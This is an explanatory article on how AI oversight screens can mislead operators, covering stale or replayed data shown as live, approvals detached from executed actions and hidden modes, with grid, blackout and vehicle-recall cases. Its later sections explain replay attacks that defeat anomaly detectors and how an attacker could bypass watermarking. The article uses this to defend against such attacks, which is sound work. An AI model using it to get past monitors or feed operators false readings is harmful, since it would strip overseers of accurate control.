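# How AI interfaces mislead their operators: old output shown as live, mismatched approvals and hidden operating modes

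## What the operator sees and what the system does

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential work often keep a person in charge of it. This operator watches the AI system and approves, corrects or stops its actions. Operators seldom directly observe what they are responsible for. A grid controller does not stand beside the power line, and someone supervising a software agent does not follow each command as it runs. Both work from a screen, so the quality of their decisions depends on how accurately the screen represents the system.

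*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It says that to intervene, people must both recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. It warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A misleading screen can create this illusion even when the controls work, because the operator sees no reason to press the stop button.

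### From measurement to action

An invented example shows where the gap can open. An AI system in the control room of an electricity grid proposes opening circuit breaker B7. A breaker is a large switch. Opening it disconnects a line, and the power that the line carried shifts to its neighbours. The path from the line to the switch runs as follows:

1. At 14:00:00 a sensor measures the current on the line and sends the value to the control room.
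2. The AI model takes in that value, concludes that the line is overloaded, and selects an action to relieve it.
3. The system stores a proposal, meaning an action that it puts forward and has not yet carried out. In this case the proposal is to open B7.
4. Display software turns the stored proposal into words, numbers and colours on a screen. This step is called rendering.
5. The operator reads the screen and approves or rejects the proposal.
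6. If the operator approves, another piece of software, the executor, sends the command and the breaker opens.

The operator sees only the rendering, while the executor acts only on the stored record, or on whatever record reaches it. There are therefore two versions of "open B7", one shown to the person and one used by the machine, and they stay the same only if the designers ensure it. The measurement also goes through several processing steps before anyone sees it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes the same observation about drone swarms in disaster response, where software filters, fuses, scores and prioritises the data before operators see it.

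AI is already used in real grid control rooms, in a more cautious form. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, so the controller does more than accept or reject a single recommendation. The B7 system is simpler but automates more. It offers one action, and software performs it once the controller approves.

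### Four questions for the screen

Before approving the B7 proposal, the operator needs to know from the screen how old the displayed information is, exactly what will run if they approve, which mode the system is in, and whether the system responded at all.

Age matters because the overload at 14:00:00 justifies opening B7 only while the overload lasts. It probably still exists twenty seconds later, but after twenty minutes a colleague may have rerouted the power, and opening B7 could push a healthy neighbouring line over its limit. Information is live if the system produced it from the present state of the world, within a stated age limit, and stale once it is older than the decision allows. A reading looks the same after twenty minutes as it did when it was current, unless the screen shows its age.

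Even when measurements are up to date, the approval screen may not match the action the operator authorises. It may read "Open B7" while the stored proposal opens B7 and then B9, or names a breaker B7 at a different substation. The operator's click authorises whatever the executor receives.

An operating mode is a state of the system that changes what its outputs mean or what the operator's commands do. In a training mode, pressing the approve button might not move any equipment. In an automatic mode, B7 might open after thirty seconds unless somebody objects, so an operator who waits for more information in effect approves the opening. Human-factors researchers use the term "mode confusion" for acting on a wrong belief about the mode.

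Finally, an empty list of proposals can mean that the AI examined the grid and found nothing to do, or that the model crashed at 13:58. If the screen shows the same blank space whenever an answer is missing, whatever the reason, a failure looks like a finding that no action is needed.

### Faults, shortcuts and tampering

A display misleads when a careful operator who relies on it forms a false belief, whether or not anyone intended that. The US Federal Aviation Administration applies a similar test in *AC 25-11B* (2014), its advisory circular on electronic displays in large aircraft. The circular calls data "misleading" only when it is wrong, the crew assumes it is correct, and the error is difficult or impossible for them to detect.

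Some misleading displays come from software faults. *LiveUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for apps that AI agents produce on request, describes a case involving a wetland sensor's record. The user asked for medium priority and the app reported an update to "normal", its label for medium, but the saved record had low priority, even after a refresh.

Other mismatches come from design shortcuts, where the software works as built but its designers settled for a label or value that was only roughly right. *AllPath* (2026), an account of an AI trading agent in real use, describes a screen that showed the time an order was submitted as the time of the trade, which led to a 17-hour misunderstanding by the operator.

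An attacker can also create a mismatch between what the operator sees and what the system does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines an attack in which members of a blockchain-based organisation approved a payment whose description named a marketing wallet and an amount, without checking the coded instruction that moved the funds.

Faults, shortcuts and tampering can look alike to the operator, but they need different defences. Ordinary testing may catch a fault. It will often miss a shortcut, because the software correctly follows a flawed specification. A check against tampering has to work even when someone who knows about it is trying to get round it.

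### Hash functions and digests

Defences against both accidental and deliberate changes often use a hash function, a fixed procedure that takes data of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The digest serves as a fingerprint of the data. The same input always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 64 characters for any input. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Because digests are short and the possible inputs are endless, some different inputs must share a digest, but a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a pair.

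In the B7 example, the system can compute a digest of the proposal when the operator approves it, and the executor can compute the digest again just before acting. If the two differ, the proposal has changed since approval and the executor should refuse to act. This comparison works only if every component writes the proposal in the same canonical form, because even a stray space changes the digest.

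Matching digests show only that two pieces of data are identical. They don't show that the data is current, because the digest of the 14:00:00 measurement will still match an hour later. They also don't show that the screen described the proposal correctly. An attacker who can replace both the proposal and the recorded digest can make them match, so the system has to protect the recorded digest too.

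### When a wrong display is worse than a blank one

An operator who sees a blank display knows that something is missing and can phone the substation, consult a second instrument or wait. A plausible false reading gives the operator no reason to do any of these. The operator will probably not approve anything from a dark B7 panel, but may well approve an action if the panel shows an overload that ended ten minutes ago.

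Aircraft certification ratings reflect this difference. The FAA circular gives examples of display failures and classes each by its worst typical effect, from Minor through Major and Hazardous to Catastrophic. Failures in the more severe classes have to be rarer.

| Flight information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Required engine readings, more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
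| Primary attitude displays (pitch and roll) | Major to Hazardous, if all fail | Catastrophic, if both mislead |
| Heading | Catastrophic, if every heading display fails | Major to Hazardous, if both pilots' primary displays mislead |

The engine rating reflects the danger of a power reading that is higher than the true power during takeoff, because the aircraft can then run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle just after leaving it. The FAA notes that it has debated this classification many times and kept it. The standby instrument is a likely explanation for the attitude rating. Pilots know to turn to it when their primary displays go dark, but when both primary displays show the same wrong value, the standby looks like the faulty one.

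A blank display is safer than a misleading one only while the operator has something else to rely on. In the heading row, losing the display is rated worse than a misleading one. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is rated Catastrophic. The milder rating for losing engine readings assumes that an automatic control is protecting the engines. If the crew depends on the readings for that protection, the loss is also Catastrophic.

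The FAA circular *Electronic Flight Displays* (October 2014) recommends that when a system detects wrong primary flight information, it should remove the information or put an "X" through the display, so that the pilot sees a failed display instead of a misleading one. The processor that produced the bad value should not also be responsible for flagging it, since a single failure could then corrupt the value and prevent the warning. The FAA lists the circular as active, although a draft FAA revision describes it as guidance with no legal force of its own.

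### An accurate screen can still invite too much trust

The form of a display can change how carefully people check an AI's output, even when the evidence stays the same. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers divided 57 people with experience in AI or machine learning evenly among three groups, though the study does not describe them as drone crews. Each person judged the same 20 alerts and recorded a decision before and after using the assigned interface. The AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six, and the researchers chose the alerts so that high confidence did not indicate a correct verdict.

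The control group saw only the AI's verdict. The dashboard group could also open charts showing which features had led to the verdict and what would have changed it. The conversational group asked a chatbot questions, and it summarised the same analyses in sentences.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
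| Self-reliance: keeping a correct first judgment when the AI was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The chatbot produced the most agreement but no gain in accuracy over the dashboard. Both interfaces beat the bare verdict, so explanations of some kind helped. But a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, and the chatbot group scored only 0.71. That group rated its interface 4.10 for usefulness, slightly higher than the 3.90 the dashboard group gave its own.

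The published tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the small accuracy gap between dashboard and chatbot is more than chance. The fall in self-reliance is the more informative result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the advice easier to accept without inspecting the evidence, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately. They propose interfaces that slow agreement, for example by requiring the operator to match the AI's claim to a trend in a chart before confirming a countermeasure.

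People who check an AI agent's actions face similar difficulties. In the first study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of a computer-using agent missed small errors that had large effects. They also could not always specify a task fully in advance, so the agent chose one of many possible approaches. Asking the user about every choice would be a burden, but some of the small choices mattered.

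### What the EU AI Act asks

European law treats the interface as part of human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system in a safe state. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers, and the person at the B7 screen is one of its "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

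These duties bear on all four questions, since nobody can interpret an output correctly without knowing its age and the system's mode. But Article 14 sets no age limit for data and does not require a mode indicator or a technical link between an approval and the action that follows, so designers and standards bodies have to supply that detail.

The duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain systems in critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical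 standards as one reason for the delay. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

It is unclear whether the B7 system would count as high-risk. Under the draft guidance on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical grid functions such as load distribution or shutdown. A tool that warns of possible outages and leaves the switching to the controller is not high-risk, provided that it is only one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. A system that proposes opening a breaker, and opens it on approval, could be high-risk or not, depending on whether its provider intends it to protect the grid or only to run it more efficiently.

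## Old or replayed output shown as live

Old output often reaches an operator through software that is working as designed. In the breaker example, suppose the data feed from the substation fails just after delivering the sensor's reading from 14:00:05, which showed 430 megawatts (MW) on a line with a limit of 400 MW. The sensor keeps measuring, but no further readings arrive.

### A stopped feed behind a working page

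The fault then spreads to the screen in four steps:

1. The control-room database keeps 430 MW as its latest value, because nothing has replaced it.
2. The operator's page requests the latest value every few seconds. The database returns 430 MW without an error, since the request itself succeeded.
3. At 14:12:00 the page redraws and prints "updated 14:12:00", taking the time from the computer's own clock.
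4. The AI model reads the same database, finds an overload again and renews its proposal to open B7.

The operator now sees a number and a recommendation that both rest on a single reading 11 minutes and 55 seconds old, and a recent time that shows only when the page was drawn. The three therefore only appear to support one another. The trading agent's screen had a similar flaw, because it showed an order's submission time as the time of the trade.

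An AI system can make an old value harder to spot by presenting it in a newly written explanation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated evidence among the new types of failure that language-model agents bring to network operations.

Some systems use old data by design. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe an energy-saving system at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile that collects network data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand and changes the settings of individual cells. A 5G cell that the system has locked to save power may report no performance data, so the software uses figures from the underlying 4G network. Both choices seem reasonable for saving energy, where demand usually shifts slowly, but 15-minute-old data would be useless for deciding whether to open B7. Anyone supervising the Rakuten system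 would also need to see when a 4G figure had replaced a missing 5G one.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traced part of the cause to control-room operators who had lost their view of the grid without realising it. That afternoon, important tools were lost both at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and at MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, which monitored a wider area.

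| Time | Event | What people did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator, which calculates the grid's condition from measurements, produces a result with too large an error | An analyst turns off its automatic five-minute runs to find the fault |
| 13:07 | The analyst completes a set of correct manual runs | The analyst forgets to turn the automatic runs back on and goes to lunch |
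| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops soon after its last valid alarm | Operators carry on as if no alarms meant no problems |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of the event, and its operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages reach IT staff, who do not tell the control room |
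| 15:05 | The first of three major lines hits a tree and goes out of service | FirstEnergy's operators do not know |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | Diagnostics look normal, so they believe they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines go out of service | Neighbouring organisations phone with warnings |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | IT staff learn of the alarm failure for the first time |

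The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. The system moved the program, still stalled, to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting mostly valid readings, and the operators could still control equipment, but they had lost the function that drew their attention to changes. The task force noted that an alarm system can raise an alarm about its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature.

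Other displays also showed old data. While both servers were down, the control room's paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds.

At about 14:40, MISO staff discovered that the estimator was not running automatically. They turned it back on, but it failed again because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had gone out of service at 14:02. An engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but the MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. MISO confirmed that the line was out only after phoning a neighbouring coordinator at about 15:29. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

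The phone calls matter as much as the software faults because they show that a second source of information does not protect an operator who has no reason to doubt the first. FirstEnergy's operators received accurate information from several outside organisations but used their own outdated information to discount it.

Stale displays were only part of the cause. Overgrown trees brought down all three lines, each while carrying less power than its rating allowed, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study what the loss of another line would do. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability organisation, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an adequate explanation and places responsibility on people and organisations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, FirstEnergy might have averted the wider failure by cutting demand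 around Cleveland and Akron. But with stale displays, operators did not know that they had lost a major line and had little reason to take such a drastic step. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and the summary of the investigation in the National Technical Reports Library gives estimates of US costs between $4 billion and $10 billion.

### Frozen camera images

A frozen picture can be harder to spot than a frozen number. A driver reversing slowly expects the view to change only a little, so a still image may look right for a second or two.

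Ford recalled 1,076,138 vehicles in 2025 because their central screen could freeze, then go black and restart. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and amended that July, Ford traced the fault to operations running in the wrong order in the wireless part of its software. It acknowledged that a frozen image could give "a false representation of where the vehicle is relative to its surroundings", and it listed no warning that the driver would receive. The driver can tell that something has failed when the screen goes black, but that happens only after the freeze.

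The regulator had sent Ford 37 complaints in January 2025, and 15 of them described a frozen image while reversing. Ford later found 232 warranty claims in North America. The company knew of one alleged minor crash and no injuries, so the known harm was small for such a large recall.

A Toyota recall of 1,024,407 vehicles shows how narrow the conditions for such a fault can be. As NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025) records, the image could freeze for up to 1.8 seconds if three things coincided:

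- The driver shifted into reverse between 0.7 and 2.6 seconds after turning on the ignition.
- The car detected movement while it was processing the first image frame.
- That processing took place between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds after the shift.

An ordinary test drive could easily miss this combination. Toyota began its bench tests after field reports from Japan. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers about 2.5 metres in 1.8 seconds, so even a short freeze matters.

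### Stored answers from language models

A cache stores earlier results so that software can avoid repeating work. Running a large language model takes time and money, so some services use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. The software converts each question into a list of numbers called an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions, and reuses an old answer if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

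This can go wrong in two ways. "Is line 12 overloaded?" and "Is line 13 overloaded?" may have very similar embeddings but different answers. The answer to the same question can also change over time. "Is line 12 overloaded?" is worded identically at 14:00 and 14:12, so even the strictest similarity threshold would allow the old answer to be returned.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured the first kind of error on streams of chat prompts, classification requests and web searches. They set limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent on the share of all queries that could receive a wrong stored answer. With a fixed similarity threshold of 0.97, GPTCache, an established caching program, had an error rate of up to 10.3 times the limit. A fixed threshold produces the same errors whatever the limit, so that worst case must belong to the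 0.5 per cent limit, which means that about 5 per cent of all queries received a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.99, the error rate was still up to 5.2 times the limit.

Tuning the threshold in advance did not reliably help either. One method set its threshold using the first tenth of a stream of queries and then kept it. When the kinds of query changed later in the stream, the method ended up answering 11 to 13 per cent of queries wrongly, against a limit of 1 per cent.

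Cui and colleagues propose random audits. When their cache, Surplus, could answer a question from storage, it sometimes sends the question to the language model instead and compares the new answer with the stored one. If it audits a small share φ of these questions and finds A wrong stored answers, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is A × (1 − φ) / φ. For example, if it audits 5 per cent and finds three wrong answers, users received an estimated 57. The estimate is right on average even if the stream of questions changes. Surplus stayed within its error limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit. But the limit is only as strict as the test for a correct answer, and on web searches the benchmark's labels were more lenient than human reviewers.

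Results also depend heavily on the kind of question. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, including shopping requests that differed in details such as item and price. Every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong. The paper's own design, GenCache, learns which details vary. About 2 per cent of its reuses were wrong on the simplest set, but its errors rose when the wording varied more.

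*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) examines the second kind of error in answers that a model had built from web pages. The researchers collected pages for 8,072 questions and fetched them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days. They counted a reused result as stale if any page behind it had changed. After 24 hours, 14.9 per cent of reused results were stale in a conventional semantic cache with expiry times, compared with 7.2 per cent in vCache and 5.2 per cent in SCALM, two more elaborate designs. In the researchers' own FreshCache, 3.3 per cent were stale in the simpler version and 0.1 per cent in a version with a small neural network that estimated the risk.

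The staleness figures count even a new banner or view counter as a change to the page. A language model judged 396 changed cases and found that the change affected the answer in only 34.3 per cent of them. The figures therefore probably overstate the number of wrong answers by a wide margin.

The simpler version of FreshCache assigns each kind of question a half-life h, the time after which there is an even chance that a page has changed. It estimates the risk that a stored answer of age t is stale as 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h), and it reuses the answer only if that risk is at most 10 per cent. This limits the answer's age to about one tenth of the half-life.

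| Kind of question | Half-life | Longest reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Traffic, weather and live streams | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused |

Eighteen minutes is far too long for somebody following a match. One likely reason for the high figure is that the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, often blocked the researchers' automated visits, so their changes weren't recorded. Live scores appeared more stable than news in an early version of the estimates, but the seven-day data reversed that order. If designers base age limits on observed changes, the limits will be too long for pages whose changes were missed.

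Software can also check with a web server whether a page has changed since a given time. In a live test, Mansoor and colleagues found that only 11.3 per cent of servers returned the standard "not modified" response, and the requests took 565 milliseconds on average.

Stored information does no harm when the operator can tell what it describes. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant at two gas power plants that answers questions about control logic, the programmed rules that can shut a turbine down. The assistant works from a versioned copy of those rules, exported from the engineering software. The copy shows which conditions could have caused a shutdown, but identifying the one that did requires measurements from the time of the event. For this kind of information, the copy's version matters more than its age, because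 a copy stays correct until someone changes the rules. Rebuilding the model of all seven controllers at one site takes less than 30 seconds on a laptop, so the plant has little reason to keep an outdated one.

### Generated interfaces whose figures do not update

Language models can now write a small application on request, with its own sliders, charts and tables. Some figures in such an interface depend on others and have to change with them. If the generated code leaves out that connection, part of the screen responds to the user while the rest still shows old values.

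*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on building interfaces and then revising each one four times. The paper sorts 2,750 failed attempts by main cause. In 586 of them, about 21 per cent, a change within the interface left dependent figures out of date. In another 289, the interface contradicted the outside system it was supposed to represent. The wetland app described earlier, which reported one priority and saved another, had the second kind of fault.

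For example, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the eight models, built a simulator for a drone's flight controller. Its interface received full marks for presentation. A tester changed the controller's gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to an error, from 2.20 to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The displayed gain changed each time, but every run gave the same results: 100.0 per cent overshoot, 10.00 seconds to settle and a remaining error of 5.000 metres.

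Looking at such a screen is a poor way to find the fault. Peng and colleagues used an automated judge that agreed with human reviewers in 87.5 per cent of a balanced set of cases. Agreement fell to 55.0 per cent, close to guessing, when the judge lacked the record of what happened as a tester operated the interface, but only to 78.3 per cent when it lacked the screenshot. An operator can similarly test a screen by changing an input whose effect is easy to predict and checking that the right figures change.

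### Recorded sessions in the live view

Operators replay past sessions to investigate incidents and train colleagues. Developers often build the replay tool from the same components as the live screen, which saves work and gives trainees a realistic view, but can also make a recording look exactly like live output. An operator might open a recording of yesterday's overload on B7, answer a phone call and return to what looks like an emergency. A colleague might also dismiss a real overload as a recording.

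A label at the top of the window is not enough, because it disappears when somebody scrolls, enlarges a chart or sends a screenshot. The software should draw the label into every frame with the original date and time, for example "RECORDED 4 December, 14:00:05". Any clock in the view should show the time of the recording, because today's time beside yesterday's power flow would mislead operators in the same way as "updated 14:12:00".

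The controls in the replay view must also be disabled. Even if the approve button is greyed out, a keyboard shortcut or a programming error might still send the command. The executor should therefore refuse every command from a replay session, so that a fault in the display cannot operate the breaker.

Recorded data can also get from the replay tool into the live database, for instance when a developer tests a new screen. Each record therefore needs a permanent field that gives its origin as live, recorded or simulated, so that the live page can reject any record not marked live. These measures protect against accidents, but an attacker who can write to the database can also change the field, so deliberate replay needs the stronger checks below.

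### How old is too old

A useful age limit depends on how fast the quantity can change and how much error the decision can tolerate:

age limit = tolerated error ÷ fastest change

If the operator can accept an error of 10 MW and the flow can change by at most 2 MW per second, a reading can be at most 5 seconds old. At 14:12:00 the B7 reading is 715 seconds old. The flow could in principle have changed by 1,430 MW since then, more than three times the line's limit, so the reading gives almost no information about the present flow.

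How long a reading stays usable can depend on the decision. At 430 MW the line is 30 MW over its limit, and the flow can change by at most 2 MW per second, so the overload needs at least 15 seconds to disappear. An operator can therefore use the reading for 15 seconds to conclude that the line is overloaded, but for only 5 seconds to conclude that the flow is within 10 MW of 430 MW. The overload may well last much longer than 15 seconds, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

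The limit has to cover all the time between the measurement and the action. If transmission takes one second, the model takes four and the operator reads for twenty, even the 15-second limit has passed before anybody clicks. Asking people to approve faster would defeat the purpose of having them check. A better design lets the operator approve the opening on condition that the overload persists. The executor then gets a new reading immediately before acting, and refuses if the overload has ended.

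The formula assumes gradual change. In 2003, each line that went out of service pushed power onto the remaining lines almost at once, and no sensible figure for the "fastest change" would have covered that jump. Systems that face sudden events need to send a notice when one occurs, and that notice should invalidate all earlier readings, however recent.

Once a reading passes its age limit, the screen should clearly show that it is old. It could display "430 MW, measured 14:00:05, STALE" in grey and disable approval. Keeping the old number on screen may help the operator diagnose the failure, but only if nobody can mistake it for a current one.

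### Timestamps, sequence numbers and heartbeats

To calculate a measurement's age, the screen needs a source timestamp, which is the time the sensor took the measurement. Every later component has to pass that time along unchanged. A total or an AI recommendation that draws on several measurements should show the age of the oldest one that matters, because one old input can make the result wrong.

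Timestamps give the wrong age for a reading when the sensor's clock and the control room's clock disagree. If the sensor's clock may be one second ahead, a reading that appears to be 5 seconds old may really be 6, so the designers should lower the limit on the displayed age to 4 seconds. Some gateways also replace the source time with the time at which they forwarded the data, so a 14:00:05 reading resent at 14:12:00 looks new.

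Sequence numbers help a receiver detect replayed or missing readings. The sensor numbers its readings 1041, 1042, 1043 and so on, and the receiver rejects any number it has already received. A jump from 1043 to 1047 shows that three readings are missing. But a feed that stops produces no gap, because no later number arrives. A receiver that loses the last number when it restarts may also accept an old series again.

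A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If heartbeats normally arrive every two seconds, the screen can mark the feed as failed after six seconds of silence. The timer should run at the receiving end, because a sender that has failed cannot report it.

Heartbeats mislead when they come from a component other than the one that has stopped. A communications program can send "running" every two seconds while the measuring program hangs. After FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08, diagnostics confirmed that the computer and its expected processes were running, but the alarm function remained frozen. The scrolling chart paper was misleading in a similar way, because the paper drive still worked after the data had stopped.

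A heartbeat should therefore depend on the work the operator relies on. An alarm system can process a harmless test event every minute and send its heartbeat only if the test alarm reaches the output. A camera can put a counter in each frame, so that the display removes the picture when the counter stops changing. An animated "live" symbol drawn by the display doesn't show that the camera is working, because it can keep moving after the camera fails.

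If the display itself freezes, as it did in Ford's vehicles, its software can't be relied on to draw a warning. Engineers can add a watchdog, a separate timer that the display software must reset at short intervals. If the resets stop, the watchdog blanks the screen or restarts the computer. It has to monitor whether new frames are being drawn, because a background task may keep resetting the timer while the picture is frozen.

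### Why a valid signature does not prove freshness

An attacker can defeat the checks described so far by writing a new timestamp or inventing the next sequence number. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The sensor computes the signature from its data with a secret key, and the control room checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the reading or its timestamp.

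But a signature, like a digest, still matches when the data is old, so an attacker who copied the signed 14:00:05 reading can send it again at 14:12:00. The receiver can detect the replay by comparing a signed timestamp with a correct clock, but not if the attacker can also set that clock back.

A random challenge removes the need for matching clocks. It works as follows:

1. At 14:12:00.0 the control room sends the sensor a new random number.
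2. The sensor takes a measurement, combines it with the random number and signs both together.
3. The reply arrives at 14:12:00.3.
4. The control room checks the signature and confirms that the reply contains the number that it sent.

Nobody could have prepared this reply before 14:12:00.0, because the random number had not yet left the control room, so the sensor must have signed the reply within the last 0.3 seconds. The number has to be long and unpredictable. With only 256 possible challenges, an attacker could record a reply to each one and wait for a repeat. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a repeat is practically impossible.

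The challenge establishes when the sensor signed the reply, but not when it took the measurement. If the measuring part has frozen at 430 MW while the signing part still works, the control room will receive a newly signed copy of an old value. An attacker who feeds false signals into the sensor will also get valid replies. The exchange also requires two-way communication, which some sensors and one-way security links do not allow.

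### Physical watermarking

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli extended the idea of a challenge from messages to the physical process in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). They considered an attacker who records sensor readings during normal operation and replays them later while interfering with the equipment, so that the readings still look normal.

Many control systems use a mathematical model to predict each measurement, and they raise an alarm when the measurements stray too far from the predictions. For one sensor, a standard detector adds up the squared errors over the last T measurements:

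g = Σ (y − ŷ)² / P

Here y is a measurement, ŷ is its prediction, and P is the variance of the difference between them in normal operation. When everything works, g averages T. With T = 10 and an alarm threshold of 18.3, false alarms occur about 5 per cent of the time. For several sensors, the detector applies the same principle using vectors and the inverse of a covariance matrix.

A replay can defeat this detector. The prediction software corrects itself with each incoming measurement, so in many systems its predictions gradually come to match the recording. The value of g then returns to its usual range, and the detector raises alarms no more often than it would without a replay.

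Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is a physical watermark. The controller adds a small random signal to each command and supplies the same signal to the prediction software. In the grid example, the controller might vary a generator's power setting slightly and look for the effect in the flow on the line. A recording contains the response to an earlier random signal instead of the current one, so it doesn't match the predictions.

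For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the average of g during a replay rises from T to

T × (1 + 2V/P), where V = b²Q / (1 − a²)

Q is the variance of the random signal and b is the strength of its effect on the measured quantity. The number a, between −1 and 1, describes how slowly an earlier error fades from the software's predictions. The factor of 2 appears because the recording both contains an old signal and lacks the new one. If P = 1, b = 1, a = 0.5 and Q = 0.375, then V = 0.5 and the average of g doubles. With ten measurements, it rises from 10 to 20, above the alarm threshold of 18.3. A single window can still fall below the threshold, so detection may take several windows.

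The watermark makes control slightly worse even when there is no attack. Mo and Sinopoli studied the standard type of controller, which minimises a weighted sum of control effort and deviations from the target. The watermark raises the average of this sum by (R + b²S) × Q, where R is the penalty that the designers attach to control effort and S reflects the penalty for the deviations that follow. This increase and the shift in g are both proportional to Q, which quadruples when the random movements double in size.

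Later work improved this trade-off between performance and detection. In *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (2015), Mo, Sean Weerakkody and Sinopoli designed random signals whose successive values are related, and a detector that checks for the response to the particular signal sent. Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar proved a stronger guarantee in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2017). For the linear systems they analysed, if false measurements keep passing their two statistical tests, the average power of the distortion from those measurements tends to zero. This is a long-run guarantee, so it does not limit what an attacker can do in the first few minutes.

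The method depends on keeping the random signal secret. An attacker who can read the actual commands and has an accurate model of the equipment can calculate the expected response and add it to the false measurements. The method also needs something the controller can vary in small steps, so it cannot watermark B7 itself, because a breaker is either open or closed. If engineers reroute power, the grid may respond differently from the model and cause a false alarm.

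The detector can also miss a stale display because of where it runs. In the B7 control room, it would probably run alongside the control software and check readings as they arrive. If the fault is between that software and the operator's page, the detector will correctly accept every new reading while the page still shows 430 MW from 14:00:05.

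## Tying an approval to the exact action

A current reading shows the operator what is happening on the line, but it does not ensure that the executor carries out the approved action. If the operator approves "open B7" at 14:00:30 and the executor acts at 14:00:50, a lot can change in those twenty seconds.

### How the approved and executed actions come apart

The simplest cause is an edit to the stored proposal after the operator clicks to approve it. An engineer may correct a name, or the AI model may revise the proposal when new readings arrive. The software may also rebuild the request with slightly different values after a network fault. If the system recorded the approval against "proposal 58", and proposal 58 has since changed to "open B1", the executor opens B1 under an approval that appears valid.

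The proposal can also stay the same while the grid changes. If another line goes out of service at 14:00:40, B7 may feed the only remaining route into a town. Opening B7 could then cut off the town's power, a consequence the operator did not weigh when approving the command.

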